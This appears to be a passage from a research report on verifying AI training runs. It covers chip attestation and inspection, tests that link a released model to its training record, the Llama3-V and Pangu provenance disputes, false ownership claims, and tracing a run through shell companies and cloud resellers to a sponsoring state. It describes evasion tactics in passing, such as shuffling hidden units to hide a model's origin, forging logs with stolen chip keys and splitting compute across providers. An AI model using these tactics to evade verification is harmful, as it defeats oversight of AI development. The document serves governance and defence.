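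An ordinary cloud customer can often accept this risk, because a large operator has little reason to attack its own machines. An operator suspected of hiding a training run may have both a motive to attack the chips and months of unsupervised access to them. In that case, a verifier can't tell from a valid signature whether the chip is intact or someone has taken its key.

Inspections like those Shavit proposes can restore some of the lost confidence. Attestations make them easier by identifying the chips that signed the record, so inspectors don't have to sample from an owner's entire stock. If someone has opened a tenth of the signing chips and the damage is visible, examining 22 of them at random finds at least one opened chip about 90% of the time. The verifier should also require every chip in the run to sign with its own key, since otherwise a single opened chip could sign for all the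 others.

The inspection has to take place after the run, or seals have to cover the time between the two. O'Gara and colleagues think tamper protection may have to withstand attackers with a state's resources.

An operator could also claim that the chip an inspector wants to see has failed and been scrapped. Cankaya and colleagues use a rate of one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours, based on Meta's training of Llama 3. At that rate, a run on 10,000 chips for 30 days would have about 144 failures. Not every failure destroys a chip, but that many failures would make the excuse believable. The rules would have to require owners to keep broken chips until inspectors had seen them.

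Inspecting chips can't show whether someone has stolen a platform's signing key, because copying a key from ordinary storage leaves no physical mark. AIBoMGen suggests keeping the key in a hardware security module, a device that signs files without releasing the key. This would stop a thief from copying the key, but a dishonest operator could still have the module sign a false record. The remedy is to put someone other than the operator in charge of the platform.

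The weak point of a network recorder is that data can leave the building without crossing the cables it monitors. Someone could carry out a storage drive, and Cankaya and colleagues also mention radio signals, power lines and heat as possible routes. The verifier would need people on site, or at least seals and cameras that the operator couldn't control.

A training history is hardest to fake when the evidence comes from several parties. Alder could sign a false bill of materials on its own, but to support it with attestations from hundreds of chips, it would have to extract hundreds of keys without inspectors noticing. It would also have to make the false history match traffic hashes that the verifier received during the run, before Alder knew which records it would have to explain.

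## Matching a released model to a training record

An investigator may have only a model file, from a public release or a leak, and want to know which logged training run produced it. If the developer has published a hash of its final weights, a matching hash makes the link certain, but changing a single weight breaks the match. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) criticise proof-of-learning as evidence in ownership disputes because it helps only if the disputed model is identical to the logged one, and a thief can easily make small changes.

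The investigator then has to show that the released model descends from the model in the training record. The available evidence depends on what someone did to the weights after the recorded training and before the release.

| Change | What it does | Evidence that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | Rounds each weight to fewer bits | Nearly identical weights; a matching hash if the investigator can repeat the rounding exactly |
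| Fine-tuning | Continues the training on new data | Similar weights; traces of the original data and their order |
| Merging | Averages the weights of several models | Similarity to each of those models, so one file may match several records |
| Pruning | Removes layers or parts of layers | Similarity in the parts that remain |
| Distillation | Trains a new model on the old one's outputs | Copied behaviour, including unusual mistakes |

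Comparing two models' outputs is an unreliable way to tell whether one was trained from the other. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured how far models' next-token predictions differ. CodeLlama, which Meta made by further training Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 than two independently trained models differed from each other. Two other methods are more reliable and use randomness from the original training. One uses the random order of the units in each layer, and the other uses the random order of the training data.

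### Comparing the weights

The order of the hidden units in a layer is arbitrary, because units can swap places without changing what the model computes. Random starting weights make every order equally likely, and the usual training methods treat all units alike. There is therefore no reason to expect unit 7 in one model to resemble unit 7 in another, unless both came from the same weights.

Zhu and colleagues' test works as follows:

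1. Take the weights of the same layer in both models, with one row per hidden unit.
2. Pair each row in one model with a row in the other, so that the paired rows are as similar as possible overall.
3. Calculate how closely the positions of the paired rows agree: r = 1 − 6 × Σ(π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1)). Here h is the number of units and π(i) is the position of the row paired with row i.
4. Convert r into a p-value, the chance of agreement at least that close between independent models.
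5. Combine the p-values from all the layers.

Suppose a layer has four units. If each is most similar to the unit in the same position, every difference is zero and r = 1. If units 1, 2, 3 and 4 pair with units 3, 1, 4 and 2, the squared differences add up to 10 and r = 1 − 60/60 = 0. With only four units, a perfect match would happen by chance one time in 24. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 units in each of these layers, so even r = 0.05 would have a p-value of about one in a billion.

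Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models with the same architecture, which form 210 pairs. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent (below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸). One of the models, Llemma, was made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, over a third as many as in its original training. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2 70B.

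The false alarm rate equals the threshold the investigator picks. At a threshold of 1%, one comparison in a hundred between unrelated models will look like a match. An investigator who compares a leaked model with 1,000 logged ones should therefore require a p-value below 0.00001 to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at about 1%. The p-values for the related pairs are small enough to meet this requirement.

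Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this version of the test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning. The model works exactly as before, but the positions no longer agree. In many language models, each hidden unit has two sets of weights, and anyone who shuffles one set has to shuffle the other in the same way. Zhu and colleagues' stronger test pairs up the units twice, once with each set, and checks whether the two pairings agree.

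This version has no mathematical guarantee on its false alarm rate, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread about as evenly as true p-values would be. It still detected the relationship after Zhu and colleagues replaced a layer with one twice as wide and trained the new layer from scratch to imitate the old one. It can also compare models of different sizes. It identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had kept when it pruned that model to make Llama 3.2 3B.

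Neither version shows which of two related models came first, or whether both descend from a third. A training record can show this if its author committed to it early enough. The tests also don't detect shared training data. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same dataset with different random starts, and the tests treated them as independent.

By the same definition, a distilled model that starts from new random weights is independent of its teacher. The stronger test did link DistilGPT2 to GPT-2, the model it was distilled from, presumably because its developers started it from some of GPT-2's weights. To link other distilled models to their teachers, an investigator needs evidence from the models' behaviour.

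### Testing a model against the order of its data

Many companies offer access to a model without releasing its weights. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) test such a model against the original developer's training transcript. Like Choi and colleagues' memorisation tests, their method relies on the fact that a model retains recent training examples better than earlier ones. A faint trace of the order of the training data survives in the finished model and in models derived from it.

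The developer takes a random sample of its training examples, computes the probability the suspect model assigns to each one, and correlates these probabilities with the examples' positions in the transcript. If the suspect model is independent of the run, the correlation should be close to zero.

The developer shuffled the data at random before training, so every order was equally likely. The p-value is the share of possible orders that would correlate with the suspect model's log-probabilities at least as strongly as the real order does. Suppose four examples came up in the order A, B, C, D, and the model's log-probabilities for them are −3.1, −2.9, −3.0 and −2.6. From least to most probable, the examples are A, C, B, D, which is close to the training order and gives a rank correlation of 0.8. Four of the 24 possible orders give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so the p-value is 4/24, or about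 17%, which is too high to be evidence of a link.

With more examples, the developer can draw m random orders and calculate

p = (1 + number of random orders with at least as high a correlation) / (m + 1)

For large samples, Kuditipudi and colleagues use a known formula instead of drawing the orders. The correlations they found were small, between 0.001 and 0.1, so sample size matters a great deal. A correlation of 0.01 has a p-value of about 16% with 10,000 examples, but below 10⁻²² with a million.

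The content of the examples doesn't affect the false-alarm rate. If a suspect model trained independently on the same Wikipedia articles, it will assign all of them higher probability, but there is no reason for the increase to be larger for those the developer happened to use last. Some texts are easier to predict than others, which adds noise. Subtracting an unrelated model's log-probabilities removes much of this noise and reduces the number of queries needed by a factor of about ten.

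Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models that other people had made by fine-tuning models from Pythia or OLMo, another family with public training data. Some were averages of several fine-tuned models. For the 12 based on OLMo, every p-value was below 0.0001. For 25 of the 29 based on Pythia, it was at most 10⁻⁸ for at least one pass through the data. The four exceptions were all among the smallest models. Three of those had p-values above 0.00001, but fine-tuning had made them much worse at predicting ordinary text, so a thief who escaped detection this way would have damaged the stolen model.

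The trace of training order fades slowly. One OLMo model trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens after its first pass through the data, and a test for the order of that first pass still gave a p-value below 0.0001, though it required 256 million tokens of queries. The developer can run the test without the model's exact probabilities by estimating them from the words the model returns.

The method can also show that a public description of a model is wrong. EleutherAI's documentation says that one Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights was trained on the deduplicated dataset. But the model's behaviour correlated with the order of the data in the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

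If the investigator has only text that the suspect model wrote, the evidence is weaker. One method counts phrases that the text shares with each part of the training data, and it needs at least several hundred thousand tokens. In another, the developer repeats the last part of training several times with the data reshuffled, then checks whether the original model assigns the text an unusually high probability compared with the copies. On OLMo 2 7B, this second method gave a median p-value of 0.0014 with 640 tokens, but a quarter of the trials gave values above 0.06. In tests on very small models, it lost its statistical power once someone had fine-tuned the model on about 1% as much data as the original training used. It might also help detect distillation if an investigator found the text that the new model learned from.

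These tests let a developer use its private transcript as evidence about a suspect model without showing anyone the data, but outsiders then have to trust the developer's result. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of the transcript, such as the relative order of the Wikipedia articles. Anyone could then repeat the test on public texts, and the developer would reveal nothing about its other data.

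### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

In 2024, two Stanford students and a third developer released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. Within days, a Hugging Face user accused them of copying MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model by Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. In the discussion *llama3-V project is stealing a lot of academic work*, the user cited matching code with renamed variables and an identical tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens.

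MiniCPM's developers investigated and posted their results in the same discussion. Llama3-V ran correctly with MiniCPM's code once they changed the parameter names. It could also read the Tsinghua bamboo slips, texts in an ancient Chinese script from the Warring States period. The team had scanned and labelled the images of the slips itself and had not published them. Liu Zhiyuan, a professor on the team, confirmed this to the news agency Xinhua, according to Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*.

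The team tested several models built on Llama 3 with about 1,000 of these images. Llama3-V and MiniCPM gave the same reading for 87% of them, while no other pair gave the same reading for any. Llama3-V misread 236 images and MiniCPM misread 194, including 182 that both misread. If there were exactly 1,000 images, both models read 752 correctly, so they must have given the same wrong reading for about 118 others. Two models that had learned the script separately would be very unlikely to share so many wrong answers.

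This evidence was especially useful because both models are based on Llama 3, so a comparison of their language layers could find a relationship even if Llama3-V's developers had done nothing wrong. The bamboo slips were evidence of work that only MiniCPM's team had done. Comparing hashes would not have helped, since Llama3-V's weights looked like a copy of MiniCPM's with random noise added.

The students admitted that their architecture was "very similar" to MiniCPM's, according to the South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model*. They apologised for not checking that Llama3-V was original, said that the third developer had written the code, and withdrew the model, according to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024). So two of the three people who had presented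 the model as their own said they hadn't known where it came from.

A committed log from MiniCPM's team would have proved that the team had the images of bamboo slips before Llama3-V appeared. Asking Llama3-V's developers for a log would probably have settled the matter faster, because an honest log would have to include the examples that taught their model to read the slips, and nobody outside MiniCPM's team should have had those examples.

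### Pangu Pro and Qwen

Huawei released the weights of its language model Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025. On 4 July, a group calling itself HonestAGI published an analysis on GitHub claiming that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* by Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), suggests that Huawei used upcycling, which turns an ordinary model into a mixture-of-experts model by reusing its layers.

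Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the weights, a measure of their spread, for each of four matrices in the attention part of every layer. Attention lets a model relate words to one another. The results give each model four curves that run from its first layer to its last. The curves for Pangu and Qwen had correlations of 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs of models they compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7.

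Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day, saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, according to The Decoder. TMTPost reported that the analysis's unnamed author had claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

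The accusers also pointed to a copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code. The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused code, but a developer can use another company's code to train its own weights from scratch. Huawei said it had followed the relevant standards in using other open-source code, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*.

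The correlation of 0.927 is suspicious but hard to interpret, because nobody knows how often two independent models would score that high. Yoon and colleagues showed that the curves stay similar when one model descends from another, including in a documented case of upcycling. But they compared only twelve models in their main table, and some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9. Each curve also tends to change smoothly from layer to layer, so the layers aren't independent evidence. Other similarity scores have misled investigators. *FNF* (2026) reports that CKA, a widely used one, is consistently high even for clearly unrelated models.

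Zhu and colleagues' stronger test, published five months earlier, would be better evidence. It works on models with different architectures, and anyone can run it because both companies have released their models' weights.

If Huawei had committed to a training log before the release, a verifier could have checked directly whether the run started from random weights, and could have repeated some of the early segments. If Huawei had started from Qwen's weights, it would have had to record that in the log or forge part of it. Alibaba could also have tested Pangu privately against the order of Qwen's training data. That test might have failed, because Huawei reported training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, over five times as many as the OLMo model had been trained on after its first pass.

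### When the accuser is lying

Most ownership tests are designed to detect stolen models, on the assumption that the accuser is honest. Many use a trigger set, a collection of inputs for which the stolen model should give unusual answers. The owner either trains the model to give those answers, which is called watermarking, or finds inputs that already produce unusual answers from the finished model, which is one form of fingerprinting. If the suspect model gives enough of the same answers, a judge concludes that it is a copy.

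Liu and colleagues showed that an accuser can prepare a trigger set that works on models the accuser has never seen. The accuser trains its own model and a few others for the same task, then slightly alters 100 images so that all of these models misclassify them. Other models often misclassify such images too. The accuser commits to the images with a timestamp and waits for someone else to release a similar model.

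They tried this against six ownership tests. With a realistic threshold, halfway between the typical scores of independent and stolen models, the false claims succeeded every time. Amazon's commercial face-analysis service gave the accuser's answers for 68% of the images, above the thresholds for five of the tests, which were between 3% and 56%. The sixth test uses a different measure and also failed. Preparing the images took less than 20 minutes, not counting the time to train the extra models. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports similar attacks on three other tests and proposes targeted fingerprints as a remedy.

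Liu and colleagues discuss several remedies, each with drawbacks:

- The judge trains independent models and rejects any trigger set that makes them look stolen too. An accuser might study those models and learn to avoid them, so the judge has to limit the number of claims or charge for them.
- The judge creates the trigger set. For fingerprints, this can wait until there is a dispute. For watermarks, every owner has to involve the judge before releasing a model.
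- The accuser proves cryptographically that it followed the rules. For fingerprints, the proof has to cover the training of its model, which requires far too much computation, and for watermarks it can't show that the accuser chose the inputs honestly.
- Developers train their models to resist altered images. In one test, this reduced the false matches from 94% to 33%, but it also lowered the model's accuracy by three percentage points, and such training takes 3 to 30 times as long. One of the ownership tests has a threshold of 29%, so even 33% would be enough for a false claim.

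A dishonest accuser could also cheat in the tests based on weights and data order, which don't use trigger sets. In Zhu and colleagues' basic test, an accuser with an unrelated model could reorder its hidden units to line up with the suspect's published weights, and the positions would then agree perfectly. This would not work against the stronger test, because reordering the units doesn't make its two pairings agree. In Kuditipudi and colleagues' test, the accuser could use the suspect model to compute the probability of each document in a public set, sort the documents by probability, and present the result as its own training order.

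Both tricks require access to the suspect model before the accuser finalizes its evidence. A timestamped commitment to the weights and the data order, published before the suspect model came out, would prevent them. In 2023, Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with such a commitment.

The commitment also includes the accuser's identity, which links the model to a name. In the invented case, Birch could commit to the weights and data order under its own name before delivering the model to Cedar. If a fine-tuned copy leaked years later, an investigator could trace it to Birch's record with near certainty, but would still have to find out whom Birch was working for.

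## From a valid record to the sponsor of the run

Tracing a leaked model to Birch's record does not show whom Birch was working for. That is harder to establish if the invented case has more parties. Suppose a state pays Cedar to produce a model. Cedar sets up Birch, now a shell company with a registered address, a bank account and no staff. Birch rents 4,000 H100 chips for 90 days from Dogwood, a cloud capacity reseller, and the chips are in Alder's data centre in a third country. Cedar's engineers log in through Birch's account, train the model and take the weights.

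At 40% of full speed, 4,000 H100s would perform about 1.2 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, which is above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25. Renting them for that time at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $17 million.

### Seven links and how they break

Tracing a model file to a state means going through a transcript, the chips, their owner, the tenant's account, the registered customer and the beneficial owner. The beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, even if someone else's name is on the register. Each link depends on different evidence, most of which is outside the transcript.

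| Link | Evidence | Who holds it | How it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights to transcript | Matching hash, lineage tests | Anyone with both the weights and the transcript | Distillation or heavy retraining before release |
| Transcript to chips | Signed snapshots and attestations | Cedar, Alder | Stolen chip keys, disabled logging |
| Chips to owner | Ownership directory, inspections | Regulator, chipmaker | Unrecorded resale, replicas with copied serial numbers |
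| Owner to tenant account | Contracts, job logs, bills | Alder, Dogwood | Only the reseller knows the tenant |
| Account to registered customer | Identity documents, logins, payments | Dogwood, banks | Stolen or borrowed account |
| Customer to beneficial owner | Company registers, share records | Registries, Birch's director, banks | Nominees who hold shares for someone else |
| Beneficial owner to sponsor | Contracts, instructions, payments, delivery of the weights | Cedar, the state, banks | Money sent through others, spoken orders, weights handed over later |

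If the links were independent and each had a 90% chance of holding, the whole chain would have a 48% chance of holding. But investigators can skip links if, for example, a bank transfer or a former employee leads them straight from the run to Cedar.

An early break can be worse than a late one because it can lead investigators to the wrong company. Shavit warns that attackers might extract a chip's keys through side channels (physical traces such as power use) and then fake its logs. If Cedar signed a false record with keys from another company's chips, the directory would correctly identify the chips' owner, but that company would have had nothing to do with the run.

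Serial numbers can mislead inspectors too. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men illegally shipped servers to China and set up non-working replicas for inspectors, bearing manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers. The paper recommends testing whether the equipment works, and suggests a stronger check in which a powered-on chip signs a challenge with its own key.

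Alder's contract is with the reseller, Dogwood, so Alder can truthfully tell investigators that Dogwood rented the chips. Dogwood has Birch's name, but Dogwood may be in another country and outside the investigators' reach.

Birch's certificate of incorporation is genuine, its director exists and its bank account pays the bills, so it doesn't have to forge anything. Nobody at Birch has any reason to complain, whereas the registered customer of a stolen account is a victim who can report the theft and show that somebody else was logging in.

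Delivery of the weights may not show who sponsored the run, because it can happen long afterward. Shavit points out that once a model exists, people can copy its weights undetectably, so Cedar could carry them to the state on a drive. If investigators later find the weights on a government computer, the state may have ordered the run, bought the finished model or stolen it.

### Where a perfect record stops

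Suppose that all the technology works. Every chip has an intact key and logs snapshots of its weights, and the transcript explains every snapshot. The record would then prove that:

- these data and settings produced these weights, starting from a particular checkpoint;
- the training ran on these 4,000 chips between two dates;
- the prover has left out no part of the run that the chips logged.

The ownership directory links the record to Alder. If the rental platform also signed the job with a key for the tenant's account, the record can be traced to Birch's account. The record can't show who paid for the run, because nothing in it depends on that.

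Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning partly for provers like Birch, who are hired to train a model for a client that checks the proof. The proof therefore doesn't need to identify the client, and an investigator who finds it later can't tell from it whether the worker trained the model for itself or for someone else.

The protocol could still leave a trace of the client, because the prover encrypts its log with the verifier's public key. If Cedar had hired outside engineers and demanded a proof of learning, the engineers would have encrypted the log with Cedar's key. Investigators who found the matching private key on Cedar's computers would have good evidence that the log was meant for Cedar. This is an inference from how the protocol works. Cedar could avoid leaving this evidence by creating a new key for each job and deleting it afterwards.

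### Clues inside the transcript

The origin of the material in a transcript may indicate who sponsored the run. The inferences below are based on what transcripts contain, not on experiments.

**The starting checkpoint.** If the run started from unpublished weights, investigators could use lineage tests to compare them with the suspects' own models. Under the chain of trust, the prover would also have to supply a record for those weights. A match with an internal Cedar model would show that the weights came from someone with access to Cedar's weights, who could be Cedar itself, a customer, a former employee or a thief.

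**Private data.** If a log contains a hash of each training example, investigators can hash files obtained from a suspect and look for matches. The test finds only exact copies, and it doesn't work if the prover mixed a secret into each hash. Unpublished data can also leave traces in the model's behaviour, as the bamboo slips did for MiniCPM.

Internal project names, unusual functions and copied errors in the training code may link it to a company's other software. These links are weaker evidence than private data because engineers change jobs and companies publish code, as the Pangu dispute showed.

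If a training run rewards a model for using one ministry's internal software, the run's sponsor probably wanted to use the model there. But a contractor might train such a model in the hope of selling it to the ministry later.

Network logs might show an upload of the weights to a storage account that Cedar controls. The sponsor receives the model, so this clue is more direct evidence of sponsorship than the others. Cedar could hide the transfer by sending the file through another rented server or moving it on a physical drive.

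A transcript is probably more useful for checking evidence found elsewhere. It establishes the dates, the number of chips and the hashes of the data and settings. Cedar's accounts might show $17 million leaving in instalments that match Birch's bills. An investigator might also find in Cedar's files a specification whose hash matches one Birch committed to before the run. Cedar would then have to explain how it had the exact settings of a run it claims to know nothing about. If the file's date is reliable and earlier than the run, a later leak from Birch can't explain it.

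### How far one clue moves the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much a clue should change an investigator's mind. If S_i means that suspect i sponsored the run and E is the evidence, then

P(S_i | E) = P(E | S_i) × P(S_i) / Σ_j [P(E | S_j) × P(S_j)]

P(S_i) is the probability that suspect i is the sponsor before considering the clue E, and P(S_i | E) is the probability after considering it. P(E | S_i) is how likely the clue would be if suspect i were the sponsor.

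Suppose there are five suspects, Cedar among them, each with a starting probability of 20%. Investigators discover that the run began from an unpublished Cedar checkpoint. Suppose also that Cedar would use its own checkpoint in half of the runs it sponsored, and that each of the other suspects would have a 1% chance of obtaining and using it. The equal starting probabilities cancel, and Cedar's probability becomes

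0.5 / (0.5 + 4 × 0.01) = 93%

The numbers in this example, including those in the table, are illustrative and don't come from any measurement.

| Chance of the clue if Cedar is the sponsor | Chance if another suspect is | Cedar after the clue | Each other suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 93% | 2% |
| 50% | 5% | 71% | 7% |
| 50% | 20% | 38% | 15% |
| 5% | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| 5% | 20% | 6% | 24% |

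In the second row, the others have a better chance of stealing the checkpoint. In the third, a rival might also plant it to incriminate Cedar. The clue still points to Cedar, but Cedar is now more likely to be innocent than guilty.

The last two rows assume that Cedar expects an investigation and avoids its own checkpoint 95% of the time. If the others are equally unlikely to use it, finding it is not evidence for or against Cedar. If they are more likely to use it than Cedar is, finding it makes Cedar a less likely sponsor. A clue that would expose a careless sponsor may therefore be worthless if the sponsor was careful, so investigators need some idea of how careful the sponsor was.

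A second clue helps only if it adds information beyond the first. Suppose investigators in the second row also find private Cedar documents in the training data. Assume the chance of this is 30% when Cedar is the sponsor and 5% when it isn't, regardless of where the checkpoint came from. The probability that Cedar is the sponsor then rises from 71% to 94%. But a thief who broke into Cedar's network may have taken both the checkpoint and the documents. If the documents are just as likely to turn up after such a theft as when Cedar is the sponsor, the probability stays at 71%.

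The list of suspects may also be incomplete. A sixth suspect with the same starting probability and the same access to the checkpoint would reduce Cedar's probability from 71% to 67%. The calculation also includes only companies as suspects, so even a 93% probability for Cedar is no evidence about whether the state paid for the run.

### Customer checks for rented chips

Banks have to identify their customers, a practice called know-your-customer (KYC). In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require companies that rent out computing power to run similar checks on customers who use enough of it to develop the most advanced models. The checks would record who was behind an account before anyone had reason to investigate it.

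The US Commerce Department proposed a rule along these lines in January 2024. According to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024), US providers of rented computing infrastructure and their foreign resellers would have to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report the training of large AI models. The law firm Blank Rome says the reports would cover known cases in which a foreign person trained a model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The department could also restrict access for certain foreign persons or countries.

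Including resellers addresses the gap between Alder and Birch. If Alder were a US provider, Dogwood would have had to check Birch's identity. But the proposal covers only US providers and their resellers, so Cedar could have gone to a foreign-owned data centre instead.

The proposal appears to have stalled. In a March 2025 copy of AGORA, a database of AI laws, the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as neither enacted nor finalised. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) lists no matching final rule. One of the two executive orders behind the proposal, Executive Order 14110, was revoked in January 2025, according to a March 2026 presidential notice on GovInfo.

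Since then, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has introduced identity checks through its export controls. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, allows case-by-case licences to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. The exporter must certify that the recipient will check its customers rigorously to prevent unauthorised remote access. The exporter must also list any remote users who are located, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered, in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

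A broader rule followed in November. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to avoid the restrictions on chip sales. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule imposes obligations on chip suppliers and on companies that hold the chips after export, including data-centre operators outside the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives the scheduled effective date as 19 November 2026 and the deadline for public comments as 18 January 2027.

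The rule requires a licence to export chips to overseas data centres that remotely supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits per operation. An H100 has about 16,000 units, so 750 of them would reach the limit and Birch's 4,000 would be more than five times the limit. If the limit applies to each provider separately, Cedar could divide the chips among six data centres and stay below it at each one, but training would then have to run over slower connections.

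Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney advise companies to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the restricted countries. If Cedar were in one of them, such a check should identify Cedar as the company behind Birch, but this depends on what the supplier knows. As Avellar and Grunewald explain, BIS guidance requires exporters to investigate warning signs and forbids them to avoid learning inconvenient facts. A newly founded company with no staff that wants 4,000 chips would be a warning sign, but an established software company that Cedar had bought for this purpose might not be.

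BIS's authority for the November rule may be open to challenge. WilmerHale notes that the agency had previously advised that export controls did not cover the service of providing computing capacity. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend its powers. The House passed that bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes another bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. A reseller that profits from not asking questions would probably make few voluntary reports.

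These rules are meant to keep chips from certain customers, not to identify who sponsored a run. The records they require could still help an investigator get from Alder to Dogwood and from Dogwood to Birch. The records would help less if Cedar and the state are in countries not subject to the restrictions, because a supplier then has little reason to check who is behind Birch.

### End-user checks

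Avellar and Grunewald propose checks that governments could introduce within about a year. They designed the checks mainly for chip buyers, but suggest extending some to cloud customers. The ratings in the table are their own judgements, not test results, and take into account state-backed buyers and companies that buy through shell companies.

| Check | What it examines | Rated effectiveness | In the invented case |
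|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced KYC | Owners and their shares, directors, intended use, sanctions lists | Medium | Finds Cedar if it appears among Birch's owners |
| KYC audit | Whether the seller made those checks properly | Medium | Exposes a reseller that skipped them |
| Line-of-business check | Whether the declared use fits the customer's known business | Low | Raises suspicion about Birch, but not about a real software company |
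| Computing audit | How much computing each customer received | Medium | Shows the size of the run |

For enhanced KYC, the seller collects the customer's registration number, ownership structure, beneficial owners and the names of its directors and large shareholders. It then compares them with government lists of restricted parties, often using commercial software that searches company records. Avellar and Grunewald warn that this software's reliability depends on its data and that it may miss owners who hide behind complicated corporate structures. The seller also makes these checks only before the sale, so Cedar could let a nominee own Birch until the check was over and take control later.

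The computing audit is the easiest to connect with a training transcript. A cloud company adds up each customer's use as

computing = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

For Birch's run, this is 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million × 4,000, or about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The run's transcript should give about the same total. If it shows only half that, either the chips were idle more than the bills suggest or part of the work is missing from the transcript. An audit of Alder would list the total under Dogwood's name, so auditors would need Dogwood's bills to separate Birch's use from that of Dogwood's other customers.

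Avellar and Grunewald expect that anyone trying to avoid such an audit could spread the work among several cloud providers. They suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. This would help if Birch opened accounts everywhere under its own name. If Cedar set up a different shell company for each provider, the providers would have to compare owners, payment accounts and patterns of use as well as customer names.

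### What a legal finding would require

Even complete customer records might not establish that the state was responsible, because the legal tests depend on different facts. The export rules mostly depend on where a company and its ultimate parent are headquartered. If Cedar owns Birch and is headquartered in a restricted country, the authorities needn't prove who ordered or paid for the run.

The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, defines a beneficial owner as the natural person (a human being) who ultimately owns or controls a customer, or on whose behalf someone carries out a transaction. Many countries use a threshold of about 25% of a company's shares as a sign of beneficial ownership. If Cedar owns all of Birch and its founder owns 60% of Cedar, the founder indirectly owns 60% of Birch.

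Ownership is harder to establish if five people each hold 20% of a company, because none of them reaches the threshold. Investigators then have to look for someone who controls the company in another way, such as through a right to appoint directors. If they find no one, many rules let them name the company's senior manager instead.

A correct answer to the ownership question could still miss the sponsor. If the state paid Cedar through a research contract but owned none of its shares, an ownership check would identify only the founder. The words "on whose behalf" are closer to sponsorship, but the answer is still meant to be a person, not a state. Ownership also concerns the company rather than a particular run. For example, Birch's owner might have let someone else use its account.

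International law requires a closer connection to hold a state responsible for a private company's conduct. Under Article 8 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001), the conduct counts as the state's if the company was acting on the state's “instructions”, or under its “direction or control”, in carrying out that conduct. According to the commission's commentary, setting up a company isn't enough to make a state responsible for everything the company later does.

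Paying for the conduct may not be enough either. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels and helped plan some of their operations. But the court did not attribute the contras' violations to the United States, because the evidence didn't show that the United States had effective control of the operations in which they took place. An international criminal tribunal later applied a looser test of "overall control" to organised armed groups, but in 2007 the International Court of Justice rejected that test for attributing a group's acts to a state.

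In the invented case, bank records showing that the state gave Cedar $17 million would establish that the state was a sponsor in the sense used here. To establish the state's responsibility under Article 8, investigators would need something like a contract that specified this run, or messages in which officials ordered Cedar to carry it out. A transcript could help show that the instructions match the run. If an official's message lists a dataset and a start date, and the transcript contains that dataset's hash and the same date, it is hard to argue that the message was about a different project.

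If Cedar were legally part of the government or exercised public powers in carrying out the run, its conduct could count as the state's without proof of specific instructions. In either case, the run would also have to break an obligation the state had accepted, such as a treaty limit on training, since training a model doesn't in itself violate international law.

The suspected state probably holds the necessary evidence. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states can't reliably learn the details of one another's computing activities without cooperation. Shavit considers a government that forces several companies to contribute chips to one run. Such an order would be an instruction under Article 8, and any of the companies could reveal it, though this might endanger its staff.

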